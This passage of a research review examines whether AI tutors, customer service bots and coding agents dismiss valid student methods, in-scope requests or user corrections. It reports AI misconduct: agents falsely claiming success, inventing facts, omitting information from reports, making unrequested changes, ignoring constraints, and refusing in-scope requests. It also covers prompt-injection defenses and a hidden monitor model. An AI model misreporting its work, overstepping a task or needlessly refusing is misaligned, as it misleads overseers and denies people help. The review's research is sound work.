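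The redirection may therefore come from the models' own preferences among solutions. The prompt could also contribute, since a leading question needs a target, and the tutor may choose one before considering the student's idea. But the fine-tuned Gemma had the same rules and redirected students less often, so the prompt doesn't force redirection.

Researchers could separate these causes by running the same conversations with small changes to the prompt. One version would drop the word "leading," another would tell the tutor to help only with this exercise, and a third would add a single reference solution. If support fell only in the third version, operators would have good reason to worry about answer keys and little about topic limits.

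### When the tutor has one model answer

Many tutoring and grading systems give the model a reference answer, with good reason. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models grade answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Each model graded them without a solution, with the correct solution and with a deliberately false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five graders, made the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or multiplying it by ten.

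The table shows the average grading error as a share of the available marks. Three human markers had an error of 0.051 when compared with their majority verdict.

| Model | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
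| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Compared with grading without a solution, every model graded better when given a correct one and much worse when given a false one. The effect is clearest for the 652 answers that human markers gave full marks, where any error means the model withheld marks from a correct answer. On average, the models withheld 29% to 60% of the marks when given a false solution, and roughly 4% to 12% when given a correct solution or none. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer.

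The comparison between correct and false solutions is strong evidence that the supplied solution affected the grading, because the grading instructions stayed the same. Those instructions told the models to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct, but also to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, so a model that trusted a false solution was partly following instructions. The false solutions differed from the correct ones mostly in their result, so the experiment is clearer evidence that models defer to a wrong answer than that they reject unfamiliar methods.

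A correct solution can also make a model grade too narrowly, though the evidence for this is weaker. When the five models were given the correct solution, the number of answers that human markers had given zero but all five models gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the solution gave the models a stricter template for rejecting different wording or rounding. This is plausible, but there were only three extra cases out of 1,151, and the models were also given stricter instructions along with the solution.

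Older language models wrote all of the graded physics answers (GPT-3.5 for these questions), so students' answers might produce different errors. But a similar problem appeared with real students. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines a mock statistics exam held at the University of Munich in January 2024. GPT-4 gave 70 students feedback based on the lecturers' solutions. Its system prompt told it to stay "strictly focused on the provided material and student inputs."

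One question asked students to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021. Ten of them correctly wrote that for each extra euro of household income, people spend 0.3021 euros more on vacations. The feedback marked this wrong and gave the less precise "30 cents" as the right figure. The lecturers' solution also gave "30 cents," which very likely explains the rejections, although the task didn't require students to round or convert.

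The exam also provided intermediate values, so students who had failed one step could still attempt the next. In several cases, the model did not account for this option and treated the student's answer as wrong. To assess these answers, the model needed the rules of the exam as well as the expected result.

Another error shows that the feedback didn't always follow the lecturers' solution. The lecture had taught two valid ways to calculate chi-squared, a statistic that measures how far two variables are from being independent, and the solution used the shorter formula. In 14 cases, the feedback displayed that formula but explained the other method, which must have confused students who knew only one of them.

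Errors like these were fairly rare. Herklotz and colleagues found at least one error in 167 of 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%). Only 30 of those 167 were for correct answers, about 2.6% of all correct answers, and not all 30 rejected the answer. In a later survey, 93% of respondents called the feedback useful. A lecturer who relied on such ratings could easily miss the ten students whose correct answers were rejected.

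Operators could prevent some of these rejections by writing better references. Writing "About 0.30 euros; accept any equivalent unit or sensible rounding" instead of "30 cents" takes only a few more words. For questions with several valid methods, operators could list the methods and add that the list may be incomplete. This may not help, though, since listing the solutions in MUSE didn't make the tutor more supportive.

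### What limits do for a class

Teachers and students often value a tutor that keeps to the course. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß et al., 2025) describes one for an online programming course about saving bees, meant for students aged 14 to 16. The tutor's system prompt instructs it to answer only questions relevant to the course, use only the supplied course files, and never give away solutions.

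Six teachers or trainee teachers and seven learners tried the tutor for 30 to 45 minutes. Its consistent focus was among the features they liked most, and the teachers rated it an average of 4.5 out of 5 as a possible addition to their materials. The learners were less enthusiastic, rating its usefulness at 3.43. Some found its answers too generic or overly cautious. Happe and colleagues attribute the caution partly to a deliberate choice to make students think, and partly to the learners being much older than the intended users, at almost 24 on average.

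Nobody counted the relevant questions that the tutor refused, and the evaluation didn't test how it handled unfamiliar methods. Its design could make such methods difficult for it. In a sample from the course files, students have to write a function that checks whether a number is even, with a hint pointing to the modulo operator, which gives the remainder after division. A student might instead check whether the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. That works too, but a tutor that may use only the files has no material on this method and would probably repeat the hint.

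A larger trial suggests that conversations can stay focused when teachers set limits on the AI. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, analyzed 1,479 conversations between school students and an AI assistant given instructions written by 16 teachers. They classified 71% of the conversations as fully on track, 28% as partly on track and 0.5% as off track. The trial had no comparison group without the teachers' instructions, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed to these results.

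Keeping to the topic is also a limited achievement. In 38% of the conversations that Liu and colleagues could assess, students reasoned at a lower level than the teacher had intended. A tutor that replaced every student's valid method with its own would still count as on track, because both methods are for the same exercise.

The Irvine course offers better evidence on students' questions. Its 455 students could use five AI tutors, each for one small project. Ma and colleagues rated the tutors' replies in a random sample of 248 conversations. About 26% of the questions were out of scope. They rated 81% of the replies to those questions as good, compared with 98% for questions in scope.

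But the 81% doesn't show how many students got an answer, because it includes polite refusals, which could also count as good replies. When a student asked for help with Lab 4, the tutor explained that it was there for the first project, suggested asking the lab's teaching assistant, and offered to help with the project instead. This was an honest referral, and the tutor may have known nothing about Lab 4. The tutors sometimes did help with other assignments when students supplied enough detail.

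The students' own ratings were less favorable. In a survey, 58% agreed that the tutors helped with the projects they were built for, but only 23% agreed that they helped with other assignments, and 32% disagreed. One author, who was also a teaching assistant in the course, rated all the replies. To the student, Lab 4 was part of the same course, and a tutor that could answer general programming questions might have been able to explain the relevant concept before sending the student elsewhere.

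A prompt can limit an AI tutor to one topic and still encourage several methods. One teacher in the trial by Liu and colleagues restricted the assistant to equivalent ratios, a topic for 12- and 13-year-olds, and told it that its main goal was to help students discover at least three strategies. About a fifth of the teachers' prompts asked students to compare alternatives in some way. An assistant with the ratio prompt has good reason to decline a question about history but welcome an unexpected way of solving a ratio problem. However, Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether such prompts led assistants to support students' own strategies more often.

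## Do customer service assistants turn away requests they should handle?

Customer service assistants do turn away requests they should handle, but little of the published evidence shows that a narrow scope is the reason. In most tests, the assistant lacked the knowledge, tools or authority to help. Companies often count a conversation as a success if no employee had to step in, which can hide a mistaken dismissal.

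### Sorting messages into a list of intents

Before large language models, a service chatbot usually ran on an intent classifier. The developer listed things a customer might want, such as checking a balance, and supplied example messages for each of these "intents." The classifier then assigned every new message to one of the intents or to "out of scope." If a dental clinic listed only booking, moving and canceling appointments, a patient who wrote "I started warfarin last week" would get a stock reply because the message matched none of them.

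Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced CLINC150, a widely used test of these classifiers, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It has 22,500 messages for 150 intents in ten domains, including banking and travel, and 1,200 out-of-scope messages such as "how are my sports teams doing." That question was out of scope because the assistant had no function for sports, not because anyone had forbidden it to discuss them.

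Larson and colleagues measured how often a classifier chose the right intent for in-scope messages and how often it recognized out-of-scope ones. When they trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, with "out of scope" as an extra class, it scored 96.9% on the first measure and only 40.3% on the second. The first score doesn't isolate wrongful rejections, because choosing the wrong intent also lowers it. Larson and colleagues considered wrongful rejections "less problematic," since the stock reply prompts the user to try again or explains what the system can do. That is reasonable if unusual wording caused the rejection, but a patient told that the assistant only handles appointments has no reason to rephrase a question about warfarin.

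Newer models recognize out-of-scope messages much better. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of intents without any training examples. It caught 85.6% of CLINC150's out-of-scope messages, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they had trained on the dataset. But Claude chose the right intent for only 89.2% of in-scope messages, compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa.

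Their other published scores imply that Claude rejected about 158 of the 4,500 in-scope messages (3.5%) and RoBERTa about 11 (0.2%). If those rates held in real use, the extra in-scope messages Claude rejected would outnumber the extra out-of-scope messages it caught whenever fewer than about one message in ten was out of scope.

### Related and unrelated messages

In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023) studied out-of-scope messages on IBM's platform for building chatbots, which more than 10,000 businesses used. They separated these messages into two kinds. A related message concerns the chatbot's business but raises a topic the chatbot doesn't support, such as a question about the latest Samsung Galaxy sent to a chatbot that only takes phone orders. An unrelated message has nothing to do with the business, such as a question to the same chatbot about galaxies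 in space.

They compared two main methods. The first treats "out of scope" as one more class, as in the BERT result above. The second, their own, lowers the classifier's confidence when a message is unlike the training examples. Suppose the classifier is 0.6 confident that a customer wants to return a phone, but the message's distance from the nearest training example is 0.7. The adjusted confidence is (1 − 0.7) × 0.6 = 0.18, which is below the platform's default threshold of 0.2, so the chatbot rejects the message.

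These are the average results in percent across their test collections:

| Method | Related messages rejected | Unrelated messages rejected | In-scope messages classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "out of scope" class | 92.8 | 32.7 | 90.4 |
| Lowered confidence | 80.8 | 71.4 | 86.4 |

The first method learned to reject the particular unsupported topics in its training data but missed two-thirds of the unrelated messages. The second was much better at rejecting unrelated messages, but its in-scope accuracy was 4 points lower. Qian and colleagues describe the two as on par for related messages, although they differed by 12 points.

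Rejecting more related messages isn't clearly better, though. The team created many of these messages by relabeling a chatbot's supported intents as unsupported. In data from Curekart, an online shop for fitness supplements, the relabeled intents include questions about side effects, expiry dates and orders. A chatbot scores well by rejecting a question about side effects, even though the shop would presumably want someone to answer it.

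The study also describes how a classifier can reject a clear request. A customer writes, "I need to talk to a agent about my retirement account." This matches two intents, one for retirement accounts and one for reaching a person. The classifier may split its confidence between them, so that neither passes the threshold, and treat the request as out of scope. Since both topics are in scope, the cause is the design of the intent list.

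### Agents that answer too much or resolve too little

Language-model agents don't need a fixed list of intents, so they can also answer when they shouldn't. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents in a simulated software company. In the case that inspired the test, an agent asks a manager to approve taking some code offline for a security inspection. The manager asks how long the inspection will take. The agent hasn't seen the answer anywhere, but it replies that the inspection should take one to two weeks.

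To build more cases, the team had a model write replies in which a colleague asks for a specific fact the agent doesn't have. They froze each conversation there and recorded the agent's next step. A second model gave 2 points if the agent recognized that it couldn't answer, 1 if it went looking for the answer, and 0 if it made something up. Among the models that completed the test, all of which are now old, the share of zeros ranged from 32% for GPT-4o to 50% for Llama 3.3 70B.

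The test mainly detects answers that go beyond what the agent knows, the kind of error that lost Air Canada its case. It can't detect needless refusals, because the agent never has the information to answer. However, an agent also gets 0 if it doesn't notice the colleague's reply or assumes the task is finished. That is a form of mistaken dismissal, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it separately, so their rates combine it with the nearly opposite error of answering without the necessary information.

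*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to ordinary customer service by simulating complaint handling. Its 2,500 scenarios, in 184 categories, are based on public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services. A model plays the customer and reveals the story gradually. The agent sees the company's record and may offer refunds, compensation or up to 200 dollars in goodwill. A conversation can end with the customer accepting the outcome or giving up on the agent.

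Between 1% and 5% of customers gave up when GPT-5 was the agent, depending on the industry, compared with 33% to 48% for GPT-4o mini and 39% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every complaint was within the agent's job, so the simulation can show when an agent fails to help with an in-scope request, but not when it gives an off-task answer. The agents also had no topic limit, so a narrow scope can't explain why customers gave up.

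Some agents offered money before they understood the problem. Qwen3-32B made its first goodwill offer in its opening reply in 92% of conversations, when customers had revealed about 19% of the relevant details. In a conversation with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a hotel guest had to change rooms at 1 a.m. because the shower wouldn't turn off. The agent offered a refund and a credit and asked how the guest's plans were affected. The guest described an exhausting hike and asked again why maintenance couldn't stop the water. The agent gave details of the refund and said it was glad to have put things right. The guest thanked it but still wanted an explanation. The conversation would probably count as an accepted outcome, although the agent ignored the guest's answer and question.

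Ng and colleagues also tested possible remedies. When agents had the customer's full story from the start, they handled complaints more fairly and engaged more directly with the problem. Written procedures reduced the share of customers who gave up on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 11% to 2%. Missing information and poor technique therefore explain much of the failure.

### How a dismissal can count as a success

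A bad experience can also discourage customers from using a chatbot again. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. The published results don't separate mistaken refusals from other negative experiences, such as wrong answers or long loops. People also may not do what they say they would. In the same survey, 49% said they would have used a company's chatbot if it had offered one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service.

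Gartner recommends "reliability over reach," which means limiting the chatbot at first to a few kinds of request it resolves well and giving customers a visible path to a person for the rest.

Many companies judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that it doesn't hand to an employee. The measure is popular because it tracks savings. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) cites a Forrester case study in which a containment rate of 25% was worth more than 13 million dollars over three years.

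Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations. It resolves 700, hands 200 to employees and wrongly tells 100 customers that it can't help, after which they leave. Its containment rate, the share of conversations not handed to employees, is 80%, although it resolved only 70% of the requests. If it handed those 100 customers to employees instead, more people would get help, but the containment rate would fall to 70%, so a manager who rewards a high rate would be rewarding the dismissals.

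Customer ratings may not reveal the problem either. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) analyzes about 70,000 support conversations, of which customers had rated only 5.55%. Many of the conversations that software labeled "neutral" in tone involved people who couldn't get into an account or finish a task. Agents' own reports are no more reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 9,876 simulated service conversations. When only the agent controlled the system, agents falsely claimed success in 44% to 52% of failures, compared with 3% when the simulated customer could check the result.

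### What a handoff to a person changes

A handoff puts the customer in contact with someone who can continue the conversation. Under *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, a handoff can be a live transfer, a support ticket for a specialist or a promise that a person will get in touch. A phone number or a link to a help page doesn't count, because the customer has to start again. For the patient on warfarin, a message that reaches the dentist is better than a phone number, since the patient may never call.

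A needless transfer can also be a dismissal, so handing over every difficult message doesn't solve the problem. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) lists "unnecessary escalation" among agents' failures, in which an agent transfers a customer whose request it could have completed or properly refused itself.

The best evidence on handoffs comes from Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment run there in August 2024 with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled standardized requests, and took over when a monitoring system flagged a problem or they saw one themselves. The table compares the agent's 11,069 chats with similar ones that workers handled alone. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

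| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged a request beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| System flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handoff | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

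When the AI couldn't handle a request and a worker took over, customers were served about as well as if they had started with a person, though it took longer. Handoffs went much worse when the customer was already frustrated. In those chats, workers also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought more effort wouldn't help.

This suggests that an assistant should hand over when it first recognizes that it can't help, not after it has refused three times. But Wang and colleagues randomly assigned workers, not types of handoff, so the frustrated customers may have had harder problems from the start. Matching them with similar chats can't fully correct for that. Containment can also mislead as a measure, because it would count every chat without a handoff as a success, even though customers rated those chats almost a full point lower than similar chats with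 a person.

### Separating scope from knowledge, tools and policy

Almost none of this evidence concerns operators telling a capable assistant to keep to one job. CLINC150 and the IBM study test whether a classifier recognizes requests that a chatbot has no function to handle. MIRAGE-Bench is about missing knowledge, and the complaint simulation is about missing information, limited authority and poor handling. Taobao kept nonstandard requests away from its AI, but the handoffs happened because the AI's ability was limited or the customer was frustrated. None of these studies changed a scope instruction while keeping everything else the same.

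To the customer, the causes can look identical. Suppose someone asks a shop's assistant to send a parcel to a new address and gets "I can't help with that." There are at least four possible reasons, each with a different remedy:

| Cause | What a good log would show | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The search found nothing about address changes | Add the instructions |
| Missing tool | The assistant understood but couldn't edit the order | Give it the tool |
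| Company policy | A rule forbids changes after dispatch | Lift the rule in a test copy |
| Narrow scope | The model or a filter judged the request off-topic | Widen the scope |

Service logs could record these reasons. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines to act must give a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. Adding an "outside scope" category would let an operator count scope refusals directly. The log should also show which layer declined, which documents and tools the assistant had, whether an employee later completed the request, and whether the customer came back within a week.

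However, an assistant may give the wrong reason for turning away a request, such as calling it off-topic when the assistant lacks the tool to handle it. Employees' corrections also need checking. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), staff rejected 9,370 of a model's suggestions, but 37.2% of those were acceptable and staff preferred a different action.

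A replay experiment would be more reliable. Researchers would take a few hundred declined requests from real logs, have people who know the business pick out those the company should have handled, and run each again in a test copy of the system. They would make one change from the table at a time, repeat each run several times, and include unchanged runs because some refusals will disappear by chance. If the assistant handled 60 of 200 requests with a wider scope and 10 with no change, the scope would account for about 50 of the dismissals. Some requests would need two changes, such as a wider scope and a new tool, so researchers should also test combinations. They should draw many of the requests from conversations that the company recorded as contained, since these will include customers who accepted a mistaken refusal and left.

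## Do coding agents ignore what users add during a task?

Coding agents sometimes ignore corrections and limits that users add during a task, but the published counts mix this with other failures to follow instructions. The same agents also make changes nobody asked for. In some cases, an agent seems to ignore an instruction but is actually unable to follow it. It is still unclear whether narrowly worded tasks make the problem worse, because the coding studies haven't tested the effect of wording on its own.

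### Dismissal without a refusal

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a program by itself, often for many steps between the user's messages. When an agent ignores a user's correction, constraint or idea, it carries on with its plan and leaves the contribution out of the code, rarely calling the message off-topic. A benchmark that counts refusals by tool-using agents will therefore miss the problem, and a user who reads only the agent's final message may miss it too.

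Many coding benchmarks can't detect whether agents ignore what users add during a task either. *SWE-Together* (2026) points out that the agent may go through dozens of rounds with files and tests while the user's request stays fixed. To test whether agents act on corrections, researchers need sessions in which users correct them.

### What recorded sessions contain

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of such sessions from developers who use Entire.io and chose to publish their logs. Entire.io logs a coding agent's work and links it to the code that the developer finally commits, or saves to the project's history. The collection was first released in April 2026, and by September it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects.

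In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and, in 45.7%, pushed back after it had finished. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

Pushback includes much more than complaints about being ignored. A language model sorted the users' messages into corrections, rejections, failure reports and everything else. "You changed the wrong file" counts as a correction, but so does "on second thought, skip the tests," where the user has changed their mind and the agent has done nothing wrong. The model agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 cases.

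Baumann and colleagues give an example of a correction in which the user pointed out that an agent had overlooked a field in an API, an interface through which programs exchange data. This would count as a mistaken dismissal only if the agent then continued without the field. In a clearer case, an agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections, and the session scored 10 out of 100 for success. The collection may lack some of the worst cases, because Entire.io doesn't capture a session if the user abandons all of the agent's work.

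Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied developers' objections in 20,574 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat and a larger set of published logs. A model extracted 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. In 38% of the episodes the agent had violated an explicit constraint, and in 10% it had gone beyond the task. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them not to. The 38% includes constraints given at the start as well as those added during the task, so it doesn't show how often agents ignored something new.

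### Doing too little and doing too much

The best figures on how often agents make both errors in everyday work come from Meta. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) categorized the problems in runs that Meta's engineers had marked "Dislike". They then had a model look for the same problems in 42,920 runs sampled from five weeks of ordinary use.

| Problem | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
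| Repeated failures in using a tool | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% |
| Infinite loops | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

Nanda and colleagues group "did not follow instructions" and "unrequested changes" under "specification drift," which means departing from what the user specified. The first category includes ignored feedback, but also ignored constraints, omitted details and excessive editing. The share of runs in which an agent ignored feedback is therefore an unknown part of the 16%.

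Both errors depart from the specification, so a remedy for one can worsen the other. If a developer penalizes every unrequested change, the agent may learn to stay out of any file that the opening request didn't name, even after the user has mentioned it. Rewarding the agent for acting on every remark may instead lead it to make changes the user didn't ask for. Tang and colleagues found agents that treated a question meant for discussion as permission to change the code.

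Meta's remedy doesn't show whether coding agents ignore what users add during a task. A second model watches the agent and, when it detects a problem, inserts guidance that the user can't see. A model that judged the next 15 steps rated the agent as recovered in 88% of runs with one intervention for specification drift. But it checked only whether the detected problem had stopped and the work was moving forward, so an agent that stopped making unrequested changes by ignoring the user's suggestions could still count as recovered.

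A better model can evidently reduce both failures to follow instructions and unrequested changes, so the trade-off between them isn't inevitable. When Nanda and colleagues compared two Anthropic models, failures to follow instructions fell from 18.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, and unrequested changes fell from 6.6% to 5.2%.

A crude filter that stops an agent from following unrelated instructions, however, can also make it ignore information it needs, as Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) found in *No More, No Less*. They took 89 programming tasks, removed a necessary fact from each request and placed it where the agent would probably come across it, such as in a file, next to an unrelated instruction. In one task, the agent had to recover records from a damaged database. The useful text gave the number of records there should be, and the unrelated text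 was an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version.

GPT-5.5 completed the task in 85% of the runs in which it had seen the useful fact, counting only tasks it could do with full instructions. But it resisted only 27% of the unrelated instructions it saw. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 77% and resisted 94%. Mavali and colleagues then tried six defenses designed to stop agents from obeying instructions planted in the text they read. With GPT-5.4 mini, one defense cut unrelated actions from 65% to 3%, but it also removed the useful fact, so task completion fell from 36% to 1%. Another defense cut unrelated actions to 7% and completion fell only to 33%, but it didn't work as well with two other models.

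These instructions came from files, which have less authority than the user. An operator could filter files strictly and still have the agent listen to the user. Still, the result is a reason to avoid using a blanket rule to stop an agent from doing too much.

### Requirements that arrive in stages

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents do better when a user reveals a task bit by bit. If agents generally ignored additions, they should do worse. The researchers built 61 tasks from 34 public projects. In one, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, then asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape.

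Twelve models attempted each task in three ways: with all the requirements given at once, with the requirements given in stages, and with the requirements given in stages plus corrections when something the user had already asked for didn't work. The final tests were the same each time. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed for three of the models and for all twelve.

| Model | All at once | In stages | In stages with corrections |
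|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| All twelve | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |

The gains don't prove that the agents handled additions well, because every new message also gave them another chance to work on the program. Allowing corrections raised the average number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, by 47%.

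A more direct measure is how agents responded to information they could not have had before the user supplied it. The new behavior worked after the agent's first response in 77.3% of cases. For the remaining cases, the tests don't show whether the agents ignored the information or tried and failed to use it, but the later results suggest that they tried and failed. When a stage failed its tests and the user reported the problem, agents made the stage fully correct within the two revisions allowed only 15.4% of the time. Even when an agent fixed the requirement in question, another stated requirement was still unmet 20.9% of the time.

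Hy3 received about four corrections per task, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra, but gained only about 3 points from them. The main problem in 44% of its failed runs was a program that would not build or run, which suggests that Hy3 often lacked the skill to do what the user asked, rather than ignoring the request.

An agent can also try to fulfill a request and fail, which looks to the user as if the agent ignored it. In 75.3% of all failed runs, the agent had not checked the feature as the user would use it, or had tested a stand-in. For example, an agent might confirm that a new internal routine works while the live program still calls the old one.

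Every addition in these tasks was an explicit request that built on the same feature, and no requirement was withdrawn. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover users who change direction or make passing remarks about other files.

### Simulating the user who pushed back

Recorded sessions contain remarks that users added during a task, but researchers can't just replay them with a new agent. If the real user wrote "don't commit that yet" and the new agent hasn't committed anything, the message makes no sense. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) addresses this by building a simulated user from each recording. A model lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish and what led the user to raise it. After each of the new agent's turns, the simulator checks this list and writes a suitable reply, so it objects to an early commit only if the agent makes one.

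Kim and colleagues tested the simulator in several ways:

- At each point in 89 recorded sessions, a model compared the simulated reply with what the real user had written. The replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity, slightly above the 51.3 of a simulator that had the user's actual later messages in its prompt.
- They replayed each session with one agent told to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to and another told to repeat them. The first agent won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half.
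- Sixteen people supplied their own sessions and read the replays. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

The simulated users therefore only roughly resemble the real ones. In 52% of the replays used for the second test, they also asked for work that the real user never requested.

The score that Kim and colleagues give an agent takes the user's effort into account:

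score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1).

Both counts leave out the opening request. If the real user sent five messages after that request, and a new agent meets 90% of the goals but needs eight, its score is 0.9 × 6/9 = 0.6. The score rightly penalizes an agent that makes the user repeat a correction, but it also penalizes one that asks a useful question, because the user has to answer.

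The simulator is weaker at detecting unrequested changes. The simulated user reacts only to things for which the recording has evidence, so it ignores anything a new agent adds that the recorded agent didn't. An agent could therefore do well in a replay by paying attention to the user, even if it also made many changes the user never asked for.

In another experiment with five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where no request depended on what happened during the work, and fourth on the 23 where some did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked fourth on the first group and first on the second. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact ranks could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Still, a model that follows a complete brief well may not be the best at taking up what the user adds later.

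### The same fault in a second file

Suppose an online shop's invoice test fails because the program rounds every total down instead of to the nearest cent. A developer tells an agent, "Fix the failing invoice test." While the agent works, she adds, "I think refunds.py has the same rounding bug." She doesn't say whether she wants the agent to fix that now.

The agent could ignore the remark, fix the invoice code and report that the test passes. It would get a full score on any benchmark that only runs the invoice test. But some customers would still get a cent too little, and the developer might reasonably assume that the agent had dealt with both files.

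The agent could instead edit refunds.py without asking, which would save her a message if she wanted the change. But the refund code may round down deliberately, for example to match the payment company's figures, and the invoice test can't detect a mistake there. A reviewer who expects a small invoice fix could also overlook the change.

The third option is to read refunds.py without changing it, finish the invoice repair, and then write, "The invoice test passes. The refund code also rounds down. I haven't changed it. Should I?" The developer has to send one short reply, and neither of the other two errors can do much harm. This is usually the best choice when her wishes are unclear. If she had written "fix that too," the question would only annoy her. If she had left the agent running overnight, it could put the second repair in a separate proposal for her to accept or reject in the morning.

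The third option works only if the agent reports what it found, and agents often don't. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares the reports agents give users with the full record of their work. The reports fell about 35 percentage points short of the record on information that would help a supervisor make decisions.

In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), researchers had agents attempt repair tasks with obstacles that only someone outside could remove. Giving the agents a tool for requesting help cut the share of runs in which they used up their entire budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. Their requests reliably named the obstacle but often left out how far the agent had got and what it had checked.

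However, a general instruction to report anything interesting can lead to false reports. In *Beyond the Task*, Rahman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that controlled a simulated household robot. When the prompt asked the agents to tell the owner about any pattern they saw, they noticed more real patterns but also reported some that didn't exist. The developer's remark about refunds.py is easier to handle, because she has already told the agent where to look.

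### Memory, ability or an early plan

An agent that never mentions refunds.py may have lost the remark. When a long session exceeds the amount of text a model can process, the software around it shortens the earlier conversation. How often this matters is very uncertain. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.3% of their episodes to lost context. In *PersonaForge* (2026), a study of more general agents, lost context accounts for about 7,000 of roughly 12,000 corrections, while ignored instructions account for only 714.

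The two studies covered different agents and probably defined lost context differently. *PersonaForge* uses a word list to find corrections, while Tang and colleagues used a model to label the cause of each episode, and its labels matched the experts' final ones 72% of the time. A forgotten remark and a disregarded one can look the same in a log. Tang and colleagues attribute the largest share of episodes, 36%, to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, which describes the problem more than it explains it. They could not determine a cause for another 27%.

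The evidence for limited ability is stronger. It includes the low repair rate that Feng and colleagues found, and *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) showed that more precise feedback can help an agent that has failed once. The WatchPoint system inspects a faulty web page and reports details such as the actual value of a layout setting. With these reports, one model repaired 57.6% of the tasks it retried, compared with 45.1% when it saw only the test errors. If the model had been disregarding feedback, more detail shouldn't have helped. But a stronger model completed fewer tasks with the reports than without them, so extra detail can also distract.

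The agent may also have settled on a plan before the remark arrived. Tang and colleagues attribute 11% of episodes to acting too early, such as deciding that a build failure is a caching problem before checking. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" and kept the record of earlier actions. Some models acknowledged that the task was missing but continued. Earlier steps can evidently keep an agent going without any task description, narrow or broad.

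### Whether narrow wording is to blame

The closest evidence on narrowness in coding agents concerns training. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would find them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, one model saw a note offering the solution in 97.5% of runs and used it in 0.5%. The agents' failure even to investigate the solution is striking, though some developers would prefer an agent to leave a ready-made answer alone.

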